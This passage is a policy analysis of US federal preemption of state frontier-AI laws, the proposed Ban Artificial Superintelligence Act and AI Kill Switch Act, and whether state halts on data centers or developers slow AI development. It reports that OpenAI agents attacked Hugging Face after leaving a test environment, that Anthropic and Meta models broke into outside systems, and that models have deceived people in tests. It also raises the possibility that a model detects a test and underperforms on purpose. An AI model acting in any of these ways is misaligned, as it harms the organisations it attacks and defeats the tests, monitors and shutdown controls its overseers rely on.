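Which state laws each bill would override depends on a few words in its text. The June draft preempted laws "specifically regulating" AI development, while the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft said "specifically targeting." A court would apply the draft's wording, and "regulating" points to what a law makes a developer do, whereas "targeting" suggests that the law's aim matters.

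Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses. California argued that it was regulating only sales, but the Court held that the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses and was therefore preempted. For the same reason, a state probably could not avoid preemption under the June draft by banning the sale of models that had skipped certain tests in training. California's later pork law survived because Congress had not preempted it.

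The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including training, testing and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. It would clearly preempt SB 53, but its effect on shutdown orders is less certain. California could probably order a company to withdraw a chatbot that customers were already using, because the draft preserved rules on activity after deployment. The state probably could not stop a training run or a test of an unreleased model, like the one in the Hugging Face attack, because that would regulate development.

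New York's data center pause would probably survive federal preemption. It applies to large data centers whether or not they train AI, and a developer can comply by training its model somewhere else. A pause only on centers that train AI would be at much greater risk. A state also couldn't be sure that the exception for "generally applicable" laws would protect it, because LawAI (2025) found little case law that shows what the phrase would mean for AI preemption.

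The data center pause would be even safer under the FRONTIER Act, which preempts only rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. The bill would preempt laws like SB 53, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names along with the New York and Illinois laws. But the bill bars states from enforcing "new" obligations, and California could argue that a duty in force since January 2026 is not new. A judge might instead read "new" to mean anything beyond the federal duties, though the sponsors could remove the ambiguity by deleting the word.

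The FRONTIER Act's list of preempted subjects does not include California's proposed shutdown power. The Act would make the federal emergency order the only way to restrict a dangerous model, but that rule would bind only federal officials. A court could still strike down a state order under conflict preemption, for example if it accepted a company's argument that Congress wanted one careful process with hearings and time limits. California could reply that Congress listed the subjects it wanted to preempt and left shutdowns out. This is a good argument, but courts do not always accept it.

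SB 27's cap on research computing could also survive, but the state might lose the reports and outside checks needed to enforce it. AB 1 would lose more, because its embedded evaluators and mandatory tests are forms of outside verification. Both bills could therefore leave California with the power to stop dangerous work but less ability to detect it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the state's attorney general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports, which would reduce this problem if they arrived quickly.

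Of the drafts, Anthropic's would be the biggest obstacle to a state shutdown order, since it was written to block such orders. It might also have stopped the advocacy groups' lawsuit against five AI companies, which asks a state court to halt development partly because of catastrophic risk. The June draft, by contrast, preserved claims under the common law and general statutes.

### Floors, ceilings and commands to the states

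A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. For example, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and many states require more. A ceiling prevents states from requiring more than federal law does. Congress can also set a ceiling without setting a minimum, as the 2025 freeze would have done.

The June draft gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours. Because the draft set a ceiling on state requirements, developers would get 15 days everywhere, and New York could not shorten the deadline even if a disaster showed it was too long. If the federal rule were a floor instead, developers would still have to meet the states' 72-hour deadline.

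Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected for this reason, telling Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling." The metaphor is slightly misleading, because there is no federal floor today and 47 states have no frontier safety law. The bill would have added protection for people in most of those states, while in California and New York it would have added some duties, removed others, and taken away the option to pass stricter ones.

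Congress can set either kind of limit because federal law is supreme, but it can't order a state to pass a law or not to pass one. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped most states from legalizing sports betting. New Jersey wanted to allow it, and the Court held that Congress could not forbid the state's legislature from changing state law. Congress could ban or regulate sports betting directly. It could also preempt state rules, but only through a law that gives private parties rights or duties.

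The Court also explained that a clause phrased as an order to states, like the one in the airline law, is valid if in effect it gives private companies a right. Supporters could have defended the 2025 freeze similarly, as giving AI companies a right to operate without state AI rules. Opponents could have replied that it created no federal rules for those companies and only told legislatures to stop regulating. The FRONTIER Act is easier to defend because its preemption clause accompanies detailed federal duties. The Act also lets state attorneys general choose whether to help enforce it, since Congress cannot force state officials to do so.

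### Do state AI laws form a costly patchwork?

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and would let one state govern companies in another. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Adam Thierer, a researcher at the R Street Institute, urged Congress to act instead of waiting for courts to decide which state laws burden interstate commerce too much. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also says one federal baseline would have value, but notes that the line between development and deployment is unclear.

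The three frontier laws so far provide little evidence of a costly patchwork. A developer can publish one safety framework for all three states if it is detailed enough for New York. It can also send the same incident report to all three states within 72 hours, which meets California's longer deadline too. Illinois's audit is an additional cost, but no other state requires one.

Some of the work of complying with state laws is duplicated. A developer may have to report one incident to four offices, one each in California and New York and two in Illinois. If it sends each state a quarterly confidential summary of internal risks, it makes 12 submissions a year, though the same document can go to all three states. It also has to register in New York and Illinois. These tasks cost money without adding much safety, so a shared filing system would be useful.

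The burden would grow if many more states passed laws. If each law cost a developer $2 million a year in staff and legal advice, twenty laws would cost $40 million a year. That is 8% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and less than 0.1% for one with $50 billion. The largest AI companies could easily afford that. Smaller developers would find it harder, but the heaviest duties in the three frontier laws do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

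A developer can comply with all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point, because obeying one never means breaking another. A developer could also comply with a Massachusetts proposal that would require an outside evaluation every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Those evaluations could also satisfy Illinois's yearly requirement, unless the two states disagreed about who was qualified to do them.

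State laws could conflict if they required different behavior from the same model, such as refusing certain questions in one state and answering them in another. A developer might adjust the service by location, but that would be much harder for a model people can download. Congress could preempt such rules without overriding state laws that agree with each other. States can also reduce duplication themselves, as California did with SB 53, which lets the state accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

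### State experiments and national influence

The case for letting states experiment is quite strong, because Congress has borrowed heavily from them. Bullock notes that the June draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. Illinois then required outside audits, and the federal bills developed that requirement further. The Hugging Face attack showed that SB 53's definition of an incident was weak, and the FRONTIER Act's is better. If Congress had enacted the ten-year freeze, it would have had much less state experience to learn from.

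Supporters of federal preemption argue that a large state's AI law is a poor policy experiment because its effects spread to other states. When a developer changes a model to comply with California law, people in Ohio get the changed model too, so Ohio can't show what would have happened without the California rule. California, New York and Illinois together have about a fifth of the country's population, but their laws affect products used nationwide. Voters in other states can influence those laws only through Congress.

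This argument supports a national law better than a freeze, because a freeze would also impose one policy on everyone. It also applies more strongly to a halt than to a transparency rule. If California delays a model, people in Ohio have to wait for it too, but they lose nothing if California makes a company publish its safety plans, which they can also read.

Another reason Bullock gives for federal regulation is that the states lack the staff to regulate frontier AI well. Under Illinois's law, companies will pay the auditors who examine them, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for audits. He fears that auditors will compete to be the least demanding. Federal licensing could prevent that, if the Commerce Department took the work seriously. But states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so he worries that broad preemption would lock in the rules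 of 2026 while models became more dangerous. A federal floor would avoid that problem, as would a ceiling that expired unless the federal rules were working. The threat of expiry would give Congress and the companies a reason to keep the rules up to date.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass people.

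In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The accord could therefore produce outside audits a year before Illinois requires them, though companies have to hire auditors before the minimum standards exist. It does not preempt state law, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation. A company that ignores it risks embarrassment and the administration's anger, but no legal penalty under the accord itself. States could make parts of it enforceable indirectly. For example, California can seek a penalty against a large developer that adds its promise of an outside audit to the safety framework it publishes under SB 53 and then breaks that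 promise.

### The position in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed preemption bill in Congress, but it has been pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The June draft had bipartisan sponsors, but ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought it unlikely to get out of committee. The senators have not published their bill, and Anthropic has promised to revise its draft. A separate bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence rather than regulate its development.

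The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then expire. If the FRONTIER Act is among them, Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce it and start again in committee. California's legislature can normally begin to act on AB 1 and SB 27 on January 7. If the state enacts them before Congress passes a preemption law, Congress will have to decide whether to remove existing protections, which is usually harder than preventing new ones.

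## The federal bill to ban superintelligence

Two progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX), announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and released its text on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in all areas, and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Other members of Congress were arguing at the time about which state AI laws to override.

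### The ban, the pause and the new department

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar published with their announcement three weeks earlier, used a broader definition. It also included systems that only matched human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Several AI companies say their goal is to match human performance, so a ban using that definition would have covered what they are trying to build. The later wording may not leave them much more room. Computers already beat people at arithmetic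 and recall, so a system that equaled people at everything else would probably surpass them overall.

The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of SB 53's threshold and the same as California's AB 1. It would take effect immediately and last until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, companies could develop or sell these systems only with a charter from the department, much as a national bank needs one from a federal regulator. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before a public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

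Roll Call also reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. But Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. A strict ban could remove products on sale today, because researchers have already caught commercial models deceiving people in tests, while a list of warning signs would only guide the department's investigations.

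A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike someone building a bomb, however, an AI developer may not know whether a model will turn out to be superintelligent. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The maximum penalty under SB 53, by comparison, is $1 million per violation.

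### Could an official recognize superintelligence in advance?

Before training starts, an official can learn how many chips a developer plans to use, for how long and on what data. Developers can also use small trial versions to estimate fairly accurately how well the full model will predict text. This estimate does not show whether the model will be able to run a company or design a virus, and later training and new tools can add abilities. An official could therefore say that a planned model would be much larger than the last one, but not whether it would meet the bill's definition of superintelligence.

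During training, the developer can save copies of the unfinished model and let officials test them. The department would first have to decide which tasks to use and which people to compare the model with. Suppose it chose 100 tasks, and a half-trained model beat the average adult at 80 of them but the average specialist at only 35. The model would be illegal only if the department compared it with the average adult. The department could choose the comparison by regulation, but a model might still detect a test and perform below its ability.

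The definition's second half is harder to apply. Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, so officials would have to infer it from narrower abilities, such as hacking or copying itself to other computers. The answer also depends on the world's defenses. A model that could disable a power grid this year might be unable to next year, after utilities have repaired their software.

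These uncertainties are a particular problem in criminal law, because due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids. It is much easier to prove that a company trained a model above 10^25 operations without permission than to prove that the model meets the definition of superintelligence. In practice, the bill would probably prevent superintelligence mainly through the computing threshold and the approval system, and the department would use the definition mainly to identify what it must never approve.

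S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence in more detail. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker of federal bills, the definition combines superhuman performance, long-term autonomous operation and the potential for a system to modify itself to get around human control. Officials can measure how long a model works without help, so at least part of the definition would be easier to test.

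### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) announced a much narrower bill. They cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example of the danger, but their draft dates from July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Virtualization Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026).

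The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down, and would have to report an incident within 15 days.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to determine that an incident had occurred before ordering a company to act. An incident would include cases where a model caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behavior. It would also include cases where a model resisted a shutdown, hid its actions from a monitor or otherwise escaped control, even if nobody was hurt. The order would have to be proportionate and could range from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown.

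The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. Disobeying could cost $20 million a day, twice the maximum under the FRONTIER Act. Unlike that act's emergency orders, these orders would have no expiry date.

The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the bill does not cover this attack, even though the sponsors cite it as an example. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill does not define "other structured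 testing," and Congress should add a definition.

Lieu and Moran's bill would still allow companies to train more capable models. Moran said AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). This approach is enough if the first serious incident leaves time to respond. But a shutdown order would come too late if a future model could evade both its developer and the government. That risk is the main reason to restrict development earlier.

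The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. An administration could misuse it against a company it disliked, or decline to use it against a friendly one. The appeals process helps against misuse but not inaction, because the bill allows the Secretary to act but does not require the Secretary to do so. A separate state power, like the shutdown orders that California is considering, would let a state act if the federal government did not. The bill does not expressly override such state powers, though a company could argue that they conflict with the federal process.

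### What Washington can do that a state cannot

A federal ban would apply in every state on the same day, so a developer could not avoid it by moving a training run to another state. If California stops a training run, the developer may be able to move it to Texas, where California's power over the company's work is uncertain.

The federal government also controls exports. The Commerce Department already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in June it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. Another Sanders bill, proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop data center construction nationwide until Congress passed an AI safety law. It would also restrict chip exports to countries without their own protections, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. A state that tried to restrict chip exports would probably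 lose in court, because in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business with Burma, on the grounds that it interfered with federal sanctions.

Federal officials can use classified information to judge how dangerous a model is. An examiner testing whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon needs to know which of its answers are correct, and the government keeps much of that knowledge secret. Intelligence agencies may also know how far foreign developers have progressed, or whether a hostile government has stolen a model. Lieu and Moran's bill would require the Secretary to consult the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a shutdown. California's emergency office has no comparable source, though federal officials could share some warnings with it.

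The Constitution forbids states to make treaties. They can cooperate with foreign governments in smaller ways, as California does by linking its carbon market with Quebec's, but they can't negotiate an arms control agreement with China. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek international bans. Congress can set that goal, but the president conducts the negotiations, and a reluctant president could make little effort to pursue it.

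### The supporters' case

The sponsors rely heavily on the summer's escapes. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, MeriTalk lists three incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organizations' systems, and one in which a Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. These incidents are good evidence that companies have trouble containing their current models, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because better isolation might have prevented several of them.

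Sanders and Casar also argue that the companies have already agreed in principle to a halt. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards, but none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Each promise had conditions, and the company decided whether they had been met. A law would give that decision to someone who does not profit from continuing. OpenAI paused its most capable training runs two days after the bill's unveiling, but only for about a week.

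Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games," according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. These employees have direct experience of the work and endorsed the bill against their financial interests. But a few endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues think, and knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone an expert on how a new department should regulate it.

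### Competition with China and other objections

The most common objection is that China would continue while the United States stopped. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead "by a lot." If he is right about the lead, the country could pause briefly without losing it, but a new department might take years to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013.

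If American developers were one year ahead and the pause lasted three years, Chinese developers who kept up their pace would draw level after one year and be two years ahead by the end. Even if export controls were effective enough to halve that pace, Chinese developers would draw level after two years and end half a year ahead. A president who opposed the new rules could also prolong the pause, perhaps without meaning to, by leaving the department's posts empty.

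Supporters can reply that winning the race gains nothing if nobody can control the result. A superintelligence that escaped its American developers would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped from a Chinese laboratory. This reply is strong if control is impossible, but if control is only difficult, it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first and how careful they are. An AI well short of superintelligence could also give a country a military advantage, and the 10^25 threshold is low enough to stop work on many such systems.

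Sanders replies that the two countries can negotiate. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had worked out a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States began putting new missiles in Europe in 1983 and agreed to destroy them only in 1987, when the Soviet Union agreed to destroy its own and both sides accepted inspections. The example supports a joint ban better than an American pause that begins before China has agreed to anything. Training runs would also be harder to count than missiles, though inspectors could start with large data centers, which are hard to hide.

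Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Congress could write such a condition into the bill, so that the pause started when China adopted equivalent limits. This would answer much of the objection, but it would also let China decide whether the United States paused.

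Some people who want strict limits have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary." Two months later, his group joined the lawsuit asking a California court to halt development at five companies.

The plan for a new department also conflicts with the administration's policy. In early September, all the G20 countries endorsed principles that advise against creating AI-specific regulators, according to Forkast. US officials, who co-hosted the effort, prefer to rely on each industry's existing agencies. Those agencies can oversee a medical device or an aircraft that uses AI, but none has general authority over the training of a frontier model. A pause would also delay useful products, though Casar says the bill would not stop all AI and that he is excited about possible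 medical breakthroughs.

### Where the two bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will expire with the current Congress in January if they do not pass. Cappelletti gave the superintelligence ban "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Trump could also veto it, and an override would require a two-thirds vote in both houses. Still, Sanders has found some common ground on the right. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that he and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, both oppose data centers.

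The AI Kill Switch Act has a sponsor from each party and would require much less of the industry. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said Congress needed to pass it that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If it expires, its main idea, a federal shutdown power, could still become law through the FRONTIER Act, which also includes one.

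## Whether a halt in one state slows AI development

Congress is unlikely to pass a ban or a pause soon, so any halt in the near future will probably come from a state. How much a state can slow AI development depends on leakage, the share of a restricted activity that moves elsewhere instead of stopping. In AlleyWatch's *New York Just Declared War on the Future* (2026), Reza Chowdhury argues that leakage is total, with companies building every gigawatt New York refuses in Virginia, Texas, Georgia or overseas. Leakage is probably lower than he claims, but for data centers it is high enough that most states can do little alone. California could do much more, because most of the leading developers are there and moving a company is harder than moving a building project.

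### Three kinds of hold on a developer

A state can have power over a developer because the developer's computers are in the state, because the company and its staff are there, or because its customers are.

New York's pause on large data centers applies only within the state, so a company can avoid it by building elsewhere. Moving costs little money if construction hasn't started. For example, a company that had spent $40 million on land, design and grid studies for a $2 billion center would lose 2% of its budget by leaving. The delay is usually a bigger problem. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a project by the research group Epoch AI that tracks them using satellite images and permits. Renting may be no faster. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), a report for the property firm JLL, found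 that only 1% of North American capacity was vacant in mid-2026 and that companies looking for space were signing contracts for 2028.

A state ban on training would be easier to avoid, at least for a company with computers outside the state. A researcher in San Francisco can start a training run on computers in Indiana, though the company would still have to find room for the run on machines that are probably busy.

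California's proposed shutdown orders and research caps rely mainly on the presence of the company and its staff in the state. To escape them, a company would have to move its researchers as well as its mailing address. Moving 5,000 employees at $150,000 each (both figures are assumptions) would cost $750 million, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's value, which PitchBook-NVCA (2026) estimated at $905 billion in June. But some specialists would refuse to move, and losing them could set the company back much more than the moving costs. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Texas in 2021, then opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023. A developer with offices in Seattle or London could shift its research there gradually, perhaps over a year or two.

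A state can also set conditions for selling to its residents. A developer can avoid these within days by blocking users in the state, but it then loses their business. A hypothetical company that earned $40 billion a year in the United States, with 12% of that from California (roughly the state's share of the population), would lose $4.8 billion a year by blocking users there. Conditions on sales have little effect on models that a developer keeps for its own use.

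### Where the computing and the developers are

Virginia has the most planned data centers, but Texas has more capacity built or under construction. The Pew Research Center analysis *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) counted more than 1,500 planned data centers in February 2026, including 287 in Virginia, 170 in Texas, 141 in Georgia, 54 in California and 6 in New York. According to a Reuters column, planned capacity is about 150 gigawatts (GW), including 35 GW in Virginia and 27 GW in Texas, though companies will probably withdraw some of these plans. JLL, which counts only existing centers and those under construction, puts Texas at 26 GW and Virginia at 13 GW.

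These figures include data centers not used for AI. The biggest AI sites are mostly in other states. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site operating in November is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and its computers draw about 1 GW. The next two are in Memphis, Tennessee, and Abilene, Texas. The five largest planned sites are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee.

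The developers are much more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are a short drive south. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), from the California Governor's Office, says the state has 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (Gil, 2026), an investor's analysis of private companies worth over $1 billion, found that Bay Area companies made up 91% of the value of the AI companies in that group. Neither figure includes Google or Meta, which are publicly traded.

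California has most of the leading American developers but under 4% of the planned data centers. Pausing data center construction there would therefore affect AI development far less than restricting the companies would.

### How much computing a halt would remove

Suppose a state hosts a share *s* of the country's planned capacity, and a fraction *r* of that capacity moves elsewhere when the state imposes a halt. The country then permanently loses *s*(1 − *r*) of its planned capacity. If *s* is assumed to be 2% and *r* 80%, the loss is 0.4%.

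Companies still build the other 1.6%, but later. If moving adds a year, the country is short the full 2% of planned capacity for that year and 0.4% afterward. If companies would otherwise have built all the planned capacity at an even pace over five years, 0.4% equals about a week of construction.

The right value of *s* for New York is uncertain. Its six projects are 0.4% of Pew's national count. But Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* counts more than 12 GW of grid requests in the state, including some for projects that are not data centers. That equals 8% of the 150 GW planned nationally, though the true share is probably well below that because many of the requests are speculative. New York's pause may also not cover some projects. Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* (2026) describes a proposed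 500 MW center in Genesee County as a test of whether the state can still influence projects already moving through the permit process.

A halt in Virginia or Texas would matter much more. Their shares in the table come from the Reuters figures, but the 2% share, the fractions that move, the one-year delay and the five-year building period are assumptions.

| State | Share of planned capacity (*s*) | Fraction that moves (*r*) | Delayed by a year | Lasting reduction | Equivalent in national construction |
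|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small data center state | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1 week |
| Texas | 18% | 80% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 9 weeks |
| Texas | 18% | 50% | 9% | 9% | 23 weeks |
| Virginia | 23% | 80% | 18.4% | 4.6% | 12 weeks |
| Virginia | 23% | 50% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 30 weeks |

The 50% rows may be more realistic for these two states. Other states could absorb New York's projects fairly easily, but they would struggle to find power, turbines and construction crews for another 35 GW. Leakage also depends on whether chips or powered data centers are scarcer. If chips are scarcer, halting data center construction in one state changes little, because the chips go to other states. Losing a large state slows development more when companies have chips but too few powered data centers to run them in.

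The American Public Power Association, citing the data firm Cleanview, reports that developers of 46 planned data centers with a combined capacity of 56 GW intend to generate their own electricity. Relying less on local grids gives developers a wider choice of sites, but they still need permits, so a state can delay a project without declaring a pause. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW power plant at one of the country's largest AI sites, which OpenAI and Oracle are developing, and Cleanview expects the project to miss its target date as a result.

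Such a delay can be serious for a single developer. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate the record more than triples in a year, so a site that would have set the record on time would be far behind the leader if it opened a year late. The industry would lose much less, because another company's site would set the record instead. The delayed company might also rent computing power from a competitor. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data center owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

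The table probably overstates the lasting effect of a temporary pause, because some projects that don't move will wait and go ahead when the state issues permits again.

### Bitcoin mining after China's 2021 ban

China's ban on bitcoin mining is the best-measured halt on a computing industry. Miners compete in rounds, using specialized computers to make enormous numbers of guesses, and the winner of each round earns new coins. Researchers estimate the network's total computing power from how quickly it completes these rounds, so they can see how that total changes when a country shuts its miners down.

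China's ban on Bitcoin mining in June 2021 caused a sharp drop in the network's computing power but almost no lasting reduction worldwide. Computing power fell 38% that month, roughly China's share just before the crackdown, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), a University of Cambridge analysis. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports a low of 57 exahashes (57 billion billion guesses) per second on June 27 and a recovery to 194 on December 21, close to the level before the ban. By February 2022 the network had reached a record 248.

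Much of the lost computing power reappeared in the United States, where it rose from 26 exahashes per second in June to 71 in January. These absolute figures are better evidence of migration than the more familiar market shares, because the American share would have risen even if no machines had moved. China had 46% of the network in April 2021, and if all its machines had simply switched off, the American share would have risen from 16.8% to about 31%. It actually reached 35.4% by August.

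The ban also caused only part of the shift. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* shows that China's share had fallen from its September 2019 level of 75.5% before the ban. American mining was already growing quickly by then, and some of its later growth would probably have happened anyway.

Some miners never left China, although the country's reported mining fell to zero in July and August 2021. In September it jumped to 22% of the world total. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had kept working and used foreign internet connections to disguise their location.

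Other miners went to Kazakhstan, whose share reached 18% in August. Power cuts followed, and the government raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered miners. By January Kazakhstan's share had fallen to 13%. An American state that takes in displaced data centers could have similar trouble with its grid and its voters.

In November 2022, New York began a much narrower halt, a two-year stop on new air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that generated electricity for bitcoin mining on site. Miners who bought power from the grid could continue, and so could plants that already had permits. At the end of 2021 New York had 9.8% of American mining, or a little under 4% of the world's, so even a complete ban could have had only a small effect on the network. The halt's effect on mining in New York is hard to isolate because bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value in 2022, which would have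 discouraged new mining anyway.

Campaigners for the pause had mainly targeted Greenidge, which mined bitcoin at its own gas-fired plant in Yates County. Interconnection.fyi's *New York Data Center Records* now lists a proposed 200 MW Greenidge data center in the same county. Halting one use of a site's electricity can lead the owner to look for another use, as well as send the original activity elsewhere.

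### How AI differs from bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is easier to move than AI development. A miner can put machines in shipping containers, run them wherever power is cheap and switch them off when it isn't. A large AI data center needs thousands of closely linked chips, heavy cooling and a huge power supply. It is also very hard to hide, since Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment.

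Bitcoin also has a built-in mechanism that replaces lost miners. The network pays out about the same number of coins however many computers take part, so when the Chinese machines shut down, every other miner earned more and had a reason to expand. AI has a weaker version of this mechanism. A shortage of computing power raises its price, which encourages companies to build more, but they may have to wait years for a grid connection.

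In other ways, AI companies could escape a state's halt more easily. They would only have to move to another state, not leave the country as Chinese miners did. New York's pause applies to data centers that companies haven't built yet, so the chips for them can go straight to another state.

The bitcoin evidence also does not show how rules on companies would affect AI development. A bitcoin mine needs a few technicians, and its owner can hire them almost anywhere, but a frontier developer depends on researchers who may not want to move.

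### California's hold on its developers

If a state restricted companies instead of buildings, the same formula could give a much larger result. Suppose California companies direct 70% of American frontier research, and a strict cap on that research caused 30% of it to move to other states or to rivals there. The lasting reduction would be 49%. Even if 80% moved, the reduction would be 14%, far more than a data center pause in New York could achieve. These inputs are guesses, and they assume that the cap survives the constitutional limits on a state's power to regulate conduct outside its borders.

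A rival developer outside California would limit how much a halt in the state delayed the most advanced models. If the best outside developer were six months behind, the next major advance might come about six months late, however much research the halt had stopped. After that, the most advanced models would improve at the outside developer's pace.

On the evidence so far, AI companies complain about California but stay there. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving if the state blocked the company's plan to become a for-profit business (The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI replied that it had "no plans to leave" (Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025)). The state approved a revised plan that October,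 so it is unknown whether the company would have left. Under its agreement with the Attorney General, OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to move its headquarters out of California, which gives the state warning but does little to stop the company from moving.

Investors have stayed too. Bay Area companies raised 51% of AI startup funding on Carta, a platform for managing company shares, in the year to June 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and the Bay Area's share was 51.5% in the year to June 2026, according to SaaStr's *The Bay Area Now Takes 51% of Every AI Venture Dollar*. Government Technology also reported sustained investment in California during 2026, although some very rich residents had moved because of a proposed tax on billionaires.

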